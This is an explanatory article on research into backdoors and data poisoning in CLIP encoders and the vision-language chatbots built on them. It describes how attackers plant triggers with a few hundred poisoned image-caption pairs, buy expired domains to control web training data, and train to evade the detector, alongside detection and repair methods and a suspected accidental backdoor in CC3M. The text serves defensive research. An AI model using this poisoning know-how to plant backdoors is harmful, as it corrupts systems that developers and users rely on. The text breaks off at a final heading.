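# Sarah Erfani's work on backdoors and universal adversarial perturbations in CLIP models

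## How CLIP is trained and where it can be attacked

Contrastive language-image pretraining (CLIP) trains two neural networks together, one for images and one for text, so that a picture and its caption get similar numerical representations. Alec Radford and colleagues at OpenAI introduced it in 2021. Developers have since built the image network into many larger systems, including chatbots that can describe photographs. The training pictures, often hundreds of millions of them, come from the public web, and nobody checks them first.

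Sarah Erfani, an associate professor in the School of Computing and Information Systems at the University of Melbourne, studies how models like CLIP fail under attack. In 2025 she published two papers on CLIP with Hanxun Huang (first author of both), Yige Li, Xingjun Ma and James Bailey. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* describes how to find maliciously altered image-caption pairs in training data, and reports that the public dataset CC3M already contained a backdoor that seems to be unintentional. *X-Transfer Attacks* presents a single faint pattern that misleads many CLIP models when an attacker adds it to almost any image.

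### Erfani's background

Erfani came to this from anomaly detection, which means finding the few records in a large dataset that don't fit with the rest. The University of Melbourne's page *Sarah Erfani* lists papers on it going back more than a decade, including one from 2016 that won a best-paper award. In 2018 she, Ma, Bailey and others detected images subtly altered to make a model err. They used local intrinsic dimensionality, a measure of how fast the number of neighbouring points grows with distance from a given point. She turned to hidden faults in training data in 2022, with Hadi Dolatabadi and Christopher Leckie, and worked on them again in 2023 with Huang, Ma and Bailey. The 2023 method looks for the smallest part of an image that still produces the model's output, and uses the size of that part to decide whether someone has tampered with the image. Erfani and Bailey were supervising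 Huang's doctorate at the time.

Erfani has made few public statements outside her research papers, and most are general. In 2025 the Australian Institute of Policy and Science gave her a Young Tall Poppy Science Award for research on AI safety assurance. ADM+S (2025), her Australian research centre on automated decision-making, quoted her as saying that the award "inspires me to keep pushing the boundaries of AI safety". On receiving an earlier prize, she told Campbell (2024), in *Sarah Erfani Women in AI Awards 2024*, that people adopt AI more readily when they trust its makers to act responsibly. Erfani (2021) was more specific about web data in *Blocking AI to keep your personal data your own*, where she objected to companies harvesting people's photographs without consent to train face recognition. She described a form of data poisoning (altering training examples to change what the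 trained model does) in which people add faint noise to their own photographs to make them useless for training.

### Two encoders and one loss

CLIP has two networks, called encoders. The image encoder turns a picture into an embedding, a list of perhaps several hundred numbers, and the text encoder turns a caption into an embedding of the same length. Because the lengths match, a computer can measure how similar a picture is to a caption, usually by the cosine of the angle between their embeddings, which is 1 if the embeddings point the same way and about 0 if the picture and caption are unrelated.

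Training proceeds in batches. Take *N* images with their *N* captions and compute the similarity of every image to every caption, which gives a square table with the true pairs on the diagonal. Write $s_{jk}$ for the similarity of image *j* to caption *k*. The loss, the number that training tries to make small, is

$$L = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\log\frac{e^{s_{jj}/\tau}}{\sum_{k=1}^{N} e^{s_{jk}/\tau}} \;-\; \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\log\frac{e^{s_{kk}/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{s_{jk}/\tau}}$$

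The first half of the loss converts each row of similarities into probabilities and measures how much probability falls on the image's own caption. The second half does the same down the columns, from caption to image. The temperature $\tau$, which the model also learns, controls how strongly a small difference in similarity affects the probabilities.

Suppose a batch has three pairs, $\tau$ is 0.1, and the first image has similarity 0.3 to its own caption and 0.1 and 0 to the other two. The exponentials are about 20.1, 2.7 and 1, so the true caption gets 84% of the probability and the image adds little to the loss. If all three similarities were equal, the true caption would get a third of the probability, and training would adjust the encoders to pull the true pair together and push the wrong pairs apart.

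This formula does not depend on whether a caption is true. The pairing is the only supervision, so a picture of a dog with the caption "a photo of a cat" affects training just as a correct pair does. Random errors mostly cancel out over millions of examples, but errors that all push the encoders in the same direction accumulate.

A trained CLIP model can sort images into classes it was not trained to recognise, which is called zero-shot classification. To classify a picture as a cat, dog or bus, the user runs the sentences "a photo of a cat", "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a bus" through the text encoder, runs the picture through the image encoder, and picks the sentence with the highest similarity to the picture. If the scores are 0.21, 0.29 and 0.12, the label is dog. Adding a fourth class requires only one more sentence. However, an attacker who can move the picture's embedding far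 enough towards the bus sentence can change the label to bus without altering the classes or the text encoder.

### From a list of links to a chatbot

A web-scale image dataset is usually a list of links, and the images stay on their original websites. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, attribute this to storage costs, privacy and copyright. LAION-5B, for instance, consists of five billion links with captions, pointing to several hundred terabytes of images. There are several hand-overs between the web page and the person who asks a chatbot about a photograph.

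| Link in the chain | Who controls it | What the next party gets |
|---|---|---|
| Web server with the image | Whoever owns the domain that day | Whatever file the server returns |
| Index of links and captions | The dataset's maintainer | Fixed addresses and fixed text |
| Downloaded copy | Each group that runs a download tool | Images that may differ from those the maintainer saw |
| Released encoder | The group that trained it | A file of numerical weights |
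| Vision-language model (VLM) | The developer who joins the encoder to a language model | Answers in words |

The weak point is the first row, because the pictures at the listed addresses can change even if a maintainer freezes the index. When a domain registration lapses, anyone can buy the name and serve a different picture from the old address, under the old caption. Two groups that download the same dataset a year apart can therefore end up with different data.

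The well-known VLMs LLaVA, BLIP2 and MiniGPT-4 each connect a CLIP image encoder to a language model, which receives the encoder's embeddings instead of the image. If the encoder gives a stop sign the embedding of something else, the language model has no other access to the image. The VLM's developer may never have seen the encoder's training images, and its users certainly have not. However, a fault in the encoder does not always carry over when the encoder is reused. In *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, Carlini and Terzis (2021) experimented on poisoned CLIP models and sometimes found that zero-shot classification went wrong while a new classifier trained on the same encoder's embeddings did not. They could not explain why.

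### Planting a fault and fooling a sound model

An attacker can go about this in two ways that call for different checks.

The first is a backdoor, which is a learned link between a trigger pattern and an output the attacker chooses. The attacker adds the trigger to some training images, pairs them with captions that name the target, and waits for someone to train a model on them. The altered image is $x' = m\odot\Delta + (1-m)\odot x$, where $x$ is the original image, $\Delta$ is the trigger, and the mask $m$ marks which pixels the trigger covers. The trained model behaves normally on images without the trigger but gives the attacker's chosen output for any image that contains it.

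An attacker can compute an adversarial perturbation without access to training, and the model may have been trained on clean data. The perturbation is a small change $\delta$ to an image, $x' = x+\delta$, that changes no pixel by more than a set amount but moves the embedding a long way. *Using quantum computing to protect AI from attack* (West and Erfani, 2023) gives an everyday example, in which a bit of graffiti on a stop sign could send a self-driving car through the junction. Usually the attacker computes a new $\delta$ for each image, but a universal perturbation is a single $\delta$ that works on nearly all images. The attacker doesn't need the victim model's weights either, because a $\delta$ computed on a surrogate encoder, a public model that resembles the victim, often works on the victim too. Surrogates are easy to find because many CLIP encoders are free to download.

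Screening a dataset can catch a backdoor but not a perturbation, because the perturbation isn't in the training data. Even a clean dataset doesn't guarantee that a downloaded encoder has no backdoor. Huang and colleagues point out that whoever trains a model can plant one during training and then publish the weights, but they study poisoned data instead.

### How little poison it takes, and what it costs

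Nicholas Carlini and Andreas Terzis, both at Google, were the first to backdoor CLIP through its training data. They searched CC3M, a set of about three million captioned web images, for captions containing a target word, then paired those captions with unrelated images that had a checkerboard patch pasted on them. The patch was 16 by 16 pixels on a 224 by 224 image, about half a percent of the area.

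The variety of captions helped the attack. Training can lower the loss by moving the image embedding towards the caption's or the caption's towards the image's, but only the first helps the attacker. When dozens of different captions are paired with the same patch, moving the patched images' embeddings is the easier way to lower the loss.

The attack worked half the time on zero-shot classification with 300 poisoned images, a poisoning rate of 0.01%. Comparable attacks on supervised classifiers (those trained on labelled classes) typically use a rate of about 1% according to Carlini and Terzis, or 1% to 10% according to Huang and colleagues. Huang and colleagues also describe "almost perfect" success against CLIP at 0.01%. The set-up may explain part of the gap between this and the original 50%, which came from a patch that was always in the same corner. Carlini and Terzis found that random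 placement makes the attack stronger when there are more than about 300 poisoned images.

Causing the model to misclassify one particular image, without a trigger, took even fewer poisoned pairs. Three in three million were enough to succeed 40% of the time. None of the poisoned models had significantly lower accuracy on ordinary images, so a standard benchmark would not have revealed the poisoning.

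Two of their further tests concern whether scale protects against backdoors. With 300 poisoned images, the backdoor worked about equally well in a dataset of 50,000 and in one of three million, which suggests that over this range the number of poisoned images matters more than their share of the dataset. Larger models were easier to backdoor. The attack never worked on a network with one million parameters but worked reliably at 30 million.

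These attacks assumed that an attacker could get images into the training data. Carlini and colleagues estimated the cost of doing so by pricing the expired domains in ten datasets. At July 2023 prices, an attacker could control at least 0.01% of the images in each dataset for less than $60 a year. (Huang and colleagues cite the same work for a figure of $10, which seems to be a slip.) For $1,000, an attacker could control at least 0.05% of LAION-400M, 0.08% of CC3M and, on the day it was released, 0.10% of COYO-700M. The CC3M share is about 2,600 images, compared with the 300 that Carlini and Terzis had used. The researchers also bought a few domains from each dataset and logged the requests. They found that people were still downloading the data, with at least 29 downloads of CC3M a month.

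Someone who buys domains controls the images but not their captions, so the attacker has to pick domains whose captions already name the target. The team replaced 1,000 such images in a private copy of LAION-400M, or 0.00025% of it, and trained a CLIP model on the result. The model mislabeled the chosen test image 60% of the time. This shows that an attack can succeed without changing the captions, but it does not show that $60 is enough to create a working backdoor, because the attack targeted a single image and did not use a trigger that works on any image.

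They also looked for signs that somebody had already carried out the attack. In CC3M they found one domain that had changed hands and now served different pictures, but it belonged to a speculator who was showing advertisements. In LAION-400M they found none. Those checks used downloads from 2022, and the prices are three years old, so we can't infer much about today's datasets from either. *Backdoor Attacks on Multi-modal Contrastive Learning* (2026), a survey, follows later research on the attack from Carlini and Terzis to triggers that attackers optimise for their effect on embeddings, and to attacks on models that several parties train together.

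The obvious remedy is for maintainers to publish a cryptographic hash of every image, a short fingerprint that changes if the file does. After Carlini and colleagues warned the maintainers, six of the ten datasets adopted such checks, though three datasets released after the warning lacked them. A strict check also discards many harmless images. By August 2022, some 183 million of LAION-400M's roughly 400 million images had changed noticeably since release, almost all of them presumably for innocent reasons, and all would fail. A matching hash shows only that the image is the one the maintainer indexed, so an image that already contained a trigger at that time would still pass.

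## Screening training data for poisoned image-text pairs

Catching a trigger that was already in an image when the maintainer indexed it requires examining the images themselves, and there are far too many to check by eye. Huang, Erfani and their coauthors train a CLIP model on the suspect data, then search for images whose embeddings are unusually far from the rest. They assume the defender controls the training but doesn't know the trigger, the target or the poisoning rate (the share of training examples that are poisoned).

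### The procedure and its cost

1. Train CLIP on the whole untrusted dataset.
2. Compute an embedding for every image with the trained encoder, and draw the images in random batches of 2,048.
3. Find each image's 16 nearest neighbours within its batch, and compute a score that rises with the image's isolation.
4. Remove the highest-scoring images and their captions.
5. Train a new model from scratch on the rest.

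This works only if the first model learns the backdoor, because an encoder that never learned the trigger is unlikely to treat triggered images differently. The defender should therefore discard that model afterwards. Captions affect the score only through that model's training.

Huang and colleagues report that their detector scores CC3M in 15 minutes on four A100 GPUs, compared with 4.1 hours and 11.2 hours for two older detectors. That time excludes the first training run, which takes about 100 GPU-hours, and the retraining, which takes nearly as much again. Scoring is therefore only about 0.5% of the total compute. A group that was going to train a CLIP model anyway needs roughly twice the compute to include the screening.

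The project page, *Detect CLIP Backdoor Samples*, describes the method as able to handle billions of samples. The scoring could probably handle that many, since the detector compares each image only with others in its batch and the work grows in proportion to the dataset. However, the first training run also takes more work as the dataset grows, and the team did not test the method on a dataset near that size.

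### Three measures of isolation

The simplest score is k-dist, the distance from an image's embedding to its *k*-th nearest neighbour. Its weakness is that some honest images have few close neighbours because their subjects are rare. Local outlier detection corrects for this by flagging a point only if its surroundings are sparser than those of its nearest neighbours. SLOF, the simplified local outlier factor, does so with a ratio:

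$$\mathrm{SLOF}_k(q)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{o\in NN_k(q)}\frac{k\text{-dist}(q)}{k\text{-dist}(o)}$$

Here *q* is the image under suspicion and $NN_k(q)$ is the set of its *k* nearest neighbours. Dimensionality-aware outlier detection (DAO) raises each ratio to a power:

$$\mathrm{DAO}_k(q)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{o\in NN_k(q)}\left(\frac{k\text{-dist}(q)}{k\text{-dist}(o)}\right)^{\mathrm{LID}(o)}$$

The exponent is the local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) around the neighbour, which Erfani had used in 2018 to detect altered images. If $F(r)$ is the probability that another point lies within distance *r*, LID is the limit of $rF'(r)/F(r)$ as *r* shrinks to zero. On a flat sheet, doubling the radius takes in four times as many points, so $F$ grows as $r^2$ and the LID is 2. Raising a ratio of distances to this exponent gives a ratio of densities, so if a point on that sheet has a k-dist three times its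 neighbour's, its surroundings are nine times as sparse.

In a simplified example with three neighbours, a suspect image has a k-dist of 0.9 and its neighbours have k-dists of 0.3, 0.45 and 0.5. The ratios are 3, 2 and 1.8, and their average, the SLOF score, is 2.27. If the local dimensionality is 2, the DAO score is the average of the squared ratios (9, 4 and 3.24), which is 5.41. A clean image surrounded by similar images has about the same k-dist as its neighbours, so it scores about 1 on both.

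### Why near-identical images look isolated

It seems odd to look for poisoned images among those with few near neighbours. They all contain the same trigger, so one would expect the encoder to put them close together.

Huang and colleagues' answer depends on how the data is batched. At a poisoning rate of 0.01%, a batch of 2,048 contains 0.2 poisoned images on average, and a poisoned image shares its batch with another less than one time in five. So its 16 nearest neighbours in the batch are nearly all clean images, which lie far from it.

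They raised the poisoning rate for a patch trigger to test how far this holds. They measured detection by AUC, the probability that a detector scores a random poisoned example above a random clean one, so random guessing would give 50%.

| Poisoning rate | Poisoned images expected per batch | k-dist AUC (%) | SLOF AUC (%) | LID AUC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.2 | 99.75 | 99.86 | 99.29 |
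| 0.1% | 2 | 100.00 | 100.00 | 69.82 |
| 1% | 20 | 100.00 | 100.00 | 0.29 |
| 5% | 102 | 100.00 | 99.87 | 0.01 |
| 10% | 205 | 95.39 | 63.00 | 1.18 |
| 10%, with *k* = 256 | 205 | 100.00 | 99.99 | 0.00 |

The explanation fits the top and bottom of the table. At 10%, enough images are poisoned to fill one another's neighbourhoods, and SLOF's score falls most of the way to chance. Raising *k* to 256, more than the number of poisoned images in the batch, brings clean images back into each neighbourhood and restores the score.

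The row for 5% shows that scarcity within the batch can't be the whole reason SLOF detects poisoned images. About 100 poisoned images in a tight cluster should easily fill neighbourhoods of 16, which would make the ratios about 1 and prevent detection, yet SLOF still ranks almost every poisoned image above almost every clean one. Huang and colleagues describe the poisoned images both as tightly clustered and as less densely packed than clean data, and the second description fits this row better. The table covers only one trigger, so detection may fail at a different poisoning rate for others. Poisoning even 1% of a web dataset by buying expired domains would be very expensive, though.

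### How well the scores separate poison from clean data

The main experiments used CC3M, which had shrunk to 2.3 million pairs because many links were dead. Huang and colleagues trained two kinds of image encoder on it, a convolutional network (ResNet-50) and a transformer that processes an image as a grid of small squares (ViT-B/16). They tried ten attacks, all with "banana" as the target, at poisoning rates between 0.01% and 0.1%.

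Six of the attacks each used a single trigger with false captions. The triggers were a black-and-white patch, a colour filter called Nashville, a faint Hello Kitty overlay (Blend), a periodic pattern (SIG), a subtle distortion (WaNet) and an optimised trigger (BLTO). Two more attacks combined three triggers, with either one target or several. The ninth was a clean-label attack, which added the trigger only to images whose captions already named the target and left the captions unchanged. The last used no trigger and was meant to make the model misclassify one chosen image.

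SLOF had an AUC of between 97.1% and 99.96% on all ten attacks with ResNet-50, and between 71% and 99% with ViT-B/16. The clean-label attack was the hardest to detect with both encoders, presumably because its images do show bananas and so belong near other pictures of bananas. Its ViT result is also hard to interpret, because the backdoor worked only 19% of the time and the encoder may have barely learned the trigger. A weak backdoor can't fully explain the low AUC, though, since the WaNet backdoor worked even less often on the ViT and SLOF still reached 97%.

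DAO has the better theory behind it but did no better in practice. On ResNet-50 it never differed from SLOF by more than 0.04 points, and on ViT-B/16 it was slightly worse on eight of the ten attacks. K-dist was the best of the three on half of the ViT attacks. On Blend, it had an AUC of 99.7%, compared with 88% for SLOF and 85% for DAO. Huang and colleagues suggest screening the data with a ResNet-50 and then training any encoder on the cleaned data, which avoids most of the difficulty. They also report that the local methods worked about as well on CC12M, which is roughly four times as large.

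Two of the group's earlier tools were unreliable here. One of them, LID, did well against the patch when used directly as a score, but was near chance against Nashville, WaNet, Blend and SIG on ResNet-50. The poisoning-rate table also shows AUCs close to zero, which means that LID separates poisoned and clean pairs almost perfectly but ranks them in the wrong order. A defender who doesn't know the poisoning rate can't tell which end of the ranking to throw away.

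Cognitive Distillation, the team's 2023 method, finds the smallest part of an image that preserves the model's output. In ordinary classifiers, a small part suggests that the image is poisoned, because the trigger alone is enough to produce the output. The team found the reverse in CLIP, so they scored images as suspicious where this part was large. This worked on ResNet-50 except against the clean-label attack, where it did no better than chance. Against the patch attack on ViT-B/16, its AUC was 8%, which suggests that a small part was again the sign of poisoning.

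### From a ranking to a cleaner dataset

With 2.3 million pairs, even an AUC of 99.86% means that, on average, about 3,200 clean pairs score higher than a poisoned one.

Suppose 230 of the pairs (0.01%) are poisoned, and the defender's threshold catches 95% of them with a false-positive rate of 0.25%. (On ResNet-50, the false-positive rate at 95% detection was below 1% for every attack except the clean-label and multi-target attacks.) The threshold catches about 219 poisoned pairs but also flags 5,750 clean ones, so under 4% of the flagged pairs are poisoned. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a particular image is poisoned, and even weaker evidence that whoever supplied it is responsible. The ranking also doesn't show whether the dataset contains any poison, because some pairs will rank in the top 10% even if all of them are clean.

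This matters much less for cleaning data, because losing a harmless pair does little damage. Huang and colleagues removed the 10% of pairs with the highest DAO scores, about 230,000, and retrained a ResNet-50 model. The attack success rate, the share of attacked images for which the model gives the attacker's chosen output, fell below 1% for seven of the nine attacks they retested. The Nashville attack still succeeded 9.6% of the time, and the attack with several targets succeeded 15% of the time.

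Filtering changed zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test with a thousand classes, by between −1.0 and +0.5 points from a starting level of about 17%. One likely reason the change was small is that CC3M contains many useless pairs, such as original captions attached to placeholders for images that are no longer available. Accuracy fell more, by an average of 3.1 points over seven datasets, when the team filtered out the three-trigger, one-target attack and then trained a new classifier on the embeddings. Removing less data also works, since 1% was enough for the patch and 5% was about enough for the other triggers.

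Two earlier defences, RoCLIP and SafeCLIP, avoid a second training run by modifying the first. RoCLIP periodically replaces images' captions with similar ones from a random pool, which breaks the link between a poisoned image and its false caption. SafeCLIP first trains on images and texts separately, then sorts pairs by how well image and caption match and applies the usual CLIP loss only to those classified as safe. *Pre-training CLIP against Data Poisoning with Optimal Transport-based Matching and Alignment* (2025) argues that earlier defences miss finer detail because they rely only on overall embeddings of images and captions.

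The table shows attack success rates, in percent, from Huang and colleagues' comparison. RoCLIP and SafeCLIP also use training objectives that compare images with images and texts with texts, so the team added such objectives to its own retraining for the results in the last column.

| Attack | No defence | RoCLIP | SafeCLIP | Filter, retrain | Filter, retrain with added objectives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
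| Patch | 100.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Clean-label | 95.0 | 0.0 | 19.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Nashville | 78.7 | 14.6 | 54.5 | 9.6 | 0.3 |
| WaNet | 83.8 | 13.4 | 9.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Blend | 75.9 | 51.4 | 53.6 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| SIG | 67.3 | 48.2 | 68.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Three triggers, one target | 79.5 | 2.0 | 32.6 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Three triggers, several targets | 74.7 | 13.9 | 30.9 | 15.0 | 0.2 |
| One chosen image | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

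RoCLIP also reduced accuracy to between 12% and 15%, while SafeCLIP kept it at about 17%. Neither had any effect on the attack on a single image, which filtering stopped completely. Accuracy was highest in the last column, between 17.4% and 17.9%, so the added objectives seem worth using whenever someone retrains.

### An attacker who knows about the detector

Huang and colleagues also tested their method against an attacker who controls training. They added the poisoned images' SLOF scores to the loss so that training would lower those scores. The backdoor still worked every time, but the detector's AUC rose from 99.86% to 100%. They explain that training can make a poisoned image blend in with one particular set of neighbours, whereas the detector draws its batches at random and can compare the image with any others.

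Huang and colleagues conclude that the detector is robust to adaptive attacks, but they tested only one trigger at one poisoning rate, with one way of lowering the score. Their choice of attacker is also odd, because it needs access to the training loss, and in their procedure the defender trains the first model. An outsider would control the data but not the loss, and they didn't test an attacker who crafts images and captions to look unremarkable after ordinary training. Their clean-label results suggest that such choices matter, since the same patch was harder to find when the captions were left true.

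### Later tests

Other groups have since used the detector as a baseline, with very different results. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities Fail to Tango*, report that filtering with DAO cut average attack success from 80% to 3.7% across nine attacks on CC3M, with 0.5% of the data poisoned. Their own method, which combines image-caption mismatch with similarity among the suspicious captions, cut it to 0.1%.

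However, the DAO figures are poor independent evidence. Four of the nine AUCs exactly match those Huang and colleagues published for ViT-B/16, although Chen and colleagues say they used ResNet-50. Two of those four are also arithmetically impossible. For the patch trigger, Chen and colleagues report that the detector can catch every poisoned image with a false-positive rate of 2.06%, which requires an AUC of at least 97.9%, but they give 95.3%.

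Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) report much worse results in *TraceGuard*, where they ran the detector on 19 attacks. It removed an average of 7.4% of the poisoned examples and 3.8% of the clean ones. For the patch trigger, which Huang and colleagues had detected almost perfectly, the figures were 4.8% and 5.0%, no better than removing pairs at random.

The set-up may account for much of this. Li and colleagues assume a defender who filters the data before training, with public encoders and no access to a model trained on the suspect data. If they applied the detector on those terms, they removed the step that makes triggered images stand out. Their version of CC3M also had only about 100,000 pairs. On three attacks the detector removed no images, clean or poisoned, which reflects where the threshold fell more than how well the scores ranked the images. Their figures for the retrained models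 are puzzling too. They report that filtering out 5% of the patch images reduced attack success by 62.5 points, while their own method removed all of them and reduced it by only 37.5.

Even so, some of the failures are probably real, because newer attacks go beyond pasting a patch on an image and swapping the caption. *ToxicTextCLIP* (2025) describes poisoning that works through the text, and reports success rates above 80% with at most a few hundred poisoned pairs. The detector scores only image embeddings, so it is poorly suited to catching this attack, which was one of the three on which it removed nothing. In the same tests, RoCLIP, which breaks up the pairings, cut the attack's success by 93 points but reduced performance on ordinary images by 18. *BadCLIP++* (2026) presents an attack built for stealth, and the detector caught only 6.3% of its poisoned examples in Li and colleagues'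 tests.

Their own filter, TraceGuard, looks for patterns shared across many pairs, such as a recurring phrase attached to unrelated pictures. It uses a public encoder and needs no preliminary training run. On average, it removed 98% of the poison along with 5.4% of the clean data. But it discarded 5% to 20% of datasets that contained no poison. When they varied the poisoning rate for the *BadCLIP++* attack, it missed the poison at all four rates they tried below 5%.

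## The unplanned backdoor in CC3M and how to check a released model

Huang, Erfani and their coauthors also ran the detector on CC3M as downloaded, without planting anything in it. They then inspected by eye the images with the highest DAO scores.

Some of the top images were placeholders reading "this image is no longer available", still paired with the original images' captions. Those captions all differ, so they shouldn't tie the placeholder to any one output.

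The other images were more suspicious. Huang and colleagues found 798 near-identical pictures, all captioned "the birthday cake with candles in the form of number icon". These made up about 0.03% of the data, and Carlini and Terzis had created a working backdoor with 300 poisoned images. The odd wording suggests a series of stock drawings, one for each number, whose captions became identical when CC3M's creators removed details such as numbers. Huang and colleagues suspected that the repetition had accidentally turned the cake into a trigger.

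### Recovering a trigger from a model

To test this, they worked backwards from the model to a trigger. They adapted Neural Cleanse, a 2019 method for ordinary classifiers:

1. Run the suspect caption through the text encoder to get a target embedding, $z^t$.
2. Choose a starting pattern $\Delta$ and a mask $m$, and apply them to training images as an attacker would, which gives altered images $x'$.
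3. Adjust the pattern and mask so that the altered images' embeddings move towards $z^t$, with a penalty for large or ragged masks.
4. After 250 rounds of adjustment, apply the result to new images and count how many the model matches to the caption.

The quantity to minimise is

$$-\,\mathrm{sim}(f_I(x'),z^t)+\alpha\lVert m\rVert_1+\beta\,\bigl(TV(m)+TV(\Delta)\bigr)$$

where $f_I$ is the image encoder and $\lVert m\rVert_1$ is the sum of the mask's values. *TV*, the total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, so it is low for smooth patterns. The weights were 0.0001 for $\alpha$ and 70 for $\beta$. The published formula has no minus sign in front of "sim". Taken literally, it would push images away from the caption, so either the sign is a slip or "sim" there means a distance.

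The size penalty matters because covering the whole image with a picture of a cake would make a model answer "cake", and that answer would be correct. A backdoor should produce the same answer from a small or faint pattern.

Huang and colleagues tested the recovered patterns on ImageNet images. According to their project page, they added the cake caption to ImageNet's thousand classes as an extra option. The pattern recovered from their own model, trained on CC3M, had an attack success rate of 92.38%. The pattern recovered from a ResNet-50 model released by OpenCLIP, an open-source project that trains and publishes CLIP models, had a success rate of 98.92%.

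### Is the cake a backdoor?

Huang and colleagues say that these results confirm the existence of unintentional backdoors in web data. The evidence is weaker than that.

They did anticipate one objection, that an optimiser can often find a pattern (a targeted universal perturbation) that pushes images towards a chosen class even in a clean model. As a control, they repeated the search with "a photo of great white shark" as the target. Two attempts gave success rates of 45.37% and 13.09%, well below the 92.38% for the cake.

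However, the shark search started from random values, while the cake search started from a cake picture with the mask set to 1 everywhere, so every test image was already a picture of a cake before any optimisation. The shark was probably a harder target in other ways too. ImageNet has two other shark classes that could take some of the predictions, but no other cake class, and the model had been trained on the cake caption hundreds of times.

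Neural Cleanse judges a trigger by the size of its mask, because a high success rate isn't unusual, but Huang and colleagues show the patterns only as pictures and don't report how much of the image the final masks covered. In *CLIP-Inspector*, Jindal, Anand and colleagues (2026) ran Neural Cleanse on CLIP models that they had adapted to particular datasets. Their supplement reports that the trigger recovered from one clean model worked 99.6% of the time. The rates aren't directly comparable, because the *CLIP-Inspector* version adjusts its penalties during the search and Huang and colleagues' version does not. Still, a rate of 92% or 99% can't establish a backdoor by itself.

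The OpenCLIP result has another problem, because that model was trained on CC12M, not CC3M. Huang and colleagues don't say whether the cake images are in CC12M or how much the two datasets overlap. If the images aren't there, the pattern works on a model that wasn't trained on them, so repetition can't be the explanation. It would be better to search CC12M for the images than for the exact caption, which may be different there because the dataset's creators left captions closer to their original wording.

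"Suspected backdoor" seems the fairest description of the cake for now, even if the link is real. A backdoor doesn't have to be planted deliberately, since an attacker who discovers an accidental link can exploit it just as well. But the cake's caption is true, unlike those in most poisoning attacks. A planted trigger also appears on many unrelated pictures, which trains the encoder to ignore everything else in the image. Repeating one whole picture trains the encoder to recognise that picture, but may not train it to ignore the rest of a scene.

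The most informative control would be to train the same model without the 798 pairs and repeat the search. If the success rate stayed high, the repeated images would not be the cause. The team might not need to train a new model for this, because it had already retrained models on CC3M without the 10% of pairs with the highest DAO scores, which probably included most of the cakes. A fairer version of the shark test would start from a photograph of a shark, with the mask at 1, and compare the final mask sizes as well as the success rates.

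### What a user can check without the data

Someone who has only the downloaded encoder can't retrain it or search its training data. They can still scan the weights for a backdoor, alter the weights to disable one, or screen each image before the model acts on it.

Jindal and colleagues scan for image triggers. *Assimilation Matters* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents AMDET, which scans for text triggers. *InverTune* (Sun, Li and colleagues) describes a repair method. *BDetCLIP* (Niu, He and colleagues, 2024) and *Test-Time Poisoned Sample Detection by Exploiting Shallow Malicious Matching in Backdoored CLIP* (Song, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describe methods for screening images.

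| Method | Access needed | Attacks tested |
|---|---|---|
| AMDET, Wang and colleagues | Weights; none of the training data | Text triggers in the text encoders of CLIP, SigLIP and LongCLIP |
| CLIP-Inspector, Jindal and colleagues | Weights, 1,000 unlabelled images and a list of possible targets | BadCLIP (prompt-tuning version), Blend, SIBA and WaNet |
| InverTune, Sun and colleagues | Weights, 50,000 clean images and a list of possible targets | Patch, Blend, SIG, WaNet, BadEncoder and BadCLIP (patch version) |
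| BDetCLIP, Niu and colleagues | Image and text embeddings, and descriptions of each class | Patch and Blend, each with and without false captions, and BadCLIP (patch version) |
| Subspace Detection, Song and colleagues | Image and text embeddings, and paraphrases of the predicted caption | Recent attacks on CLIP |

Two different attacks share the name BadCLIP, and a defence that stops one may not stop the other. One targets prompt tuning, a way of adapting CLIP that leaves both encoders unchanged and trains a small extra network to adjust the text prompts. The other fine-tunes the model on images with an optimised patch.

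### Scanning the weights

CLIP-Inspector also recovers triggers, but unlike the cake experiment, it repeats the search for every candidate class and compares the results. For each class, it looks for a single change of at most 4/255 of the brightness range per pixel that moves 1,000 unrelated images into that class. If one class is far easier to reach than the others, it is probably a backdoor's target. In one model with a BadCLIP backdoor, the trigger recovered for the true target worked 95% of the time, 66 percentage points more than the trigger for any other class.

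The tool combines each class's success rate with how low the search's loss was, and flags the model if any class scores at least two standard deviations above the average. Jindal and colleagues tested it on 50 prompt-tuned models. It caught 38 of the 40 with backdoors and wrongly flagged one of the ten clean ones. A scan of 50 classes took less than an hour on one A100 GPU. The researchers also built an attack that responds only to the exact trigger, not to close approximations. The tool still caught it in eight of ten models, and the attack's success rate fell from 99% to 64%.

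These tests concern a company that sends its data to an outside provider and gets an adapted model back. A test in the supplement is more relevant to someone who downloads an encoder, because the backdoor was in the image encoder itself. *CLIP-Inspector* gave all three such models scores well above the threshold, which is encouraging, though three models is a small sample.

The need for a list of targets is a bigger limitation. In the main tests, the 50 candidate classes always included the true target. A general-purpose encoder accepts any sentence as a class, and nobody would think to put the cake caption on the list.

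AMDET looks for a side effect of the backdoor, so it doesn't need a list. A text encoder splits a sentence into tokens (words or parts of words), and a mechanism called attention controls how much each token influences the others. Wang and colleagues found that a trigger word attracts most of the attention, which makes the representations of all the tokens unusually similar. AMDET inserts an adjustable embedding into ordinary sentences and tests whether optimising it can reproduce this effect. A scan takes about five minutes on a consumer GPU.

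On 3,600 models, AMDET had an F1 score of 89.9%, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of backdoors caught. It examines only the text encoder, so it can't detect image triggers such as a patch or a cake. Wang and colleagues also found backdoor-like features in OpenAI's official CLIP model that nobody seems to have planted, so the cake isn't the only suspected unplanned backdoor. They distinguish these features from planted backdoors by examining how the loss changes around the recovered embedding.

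An alarm from either scanner is weaker evidence than these scores suggest if few released models have backdoors. Suppose 1% do, and a scanner catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 10% of clean models, as CLIP-Inspector did. Out of 1,000 models, it would flag about 10 with backdoors and 99 without, so fewer than one in ten flagged models would have a backdoor. CLIP-Inspector's true false-alarm rate could also be quite different from 10%, since its test included only ten clean models.

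### Repairing a model that may have a backdoor

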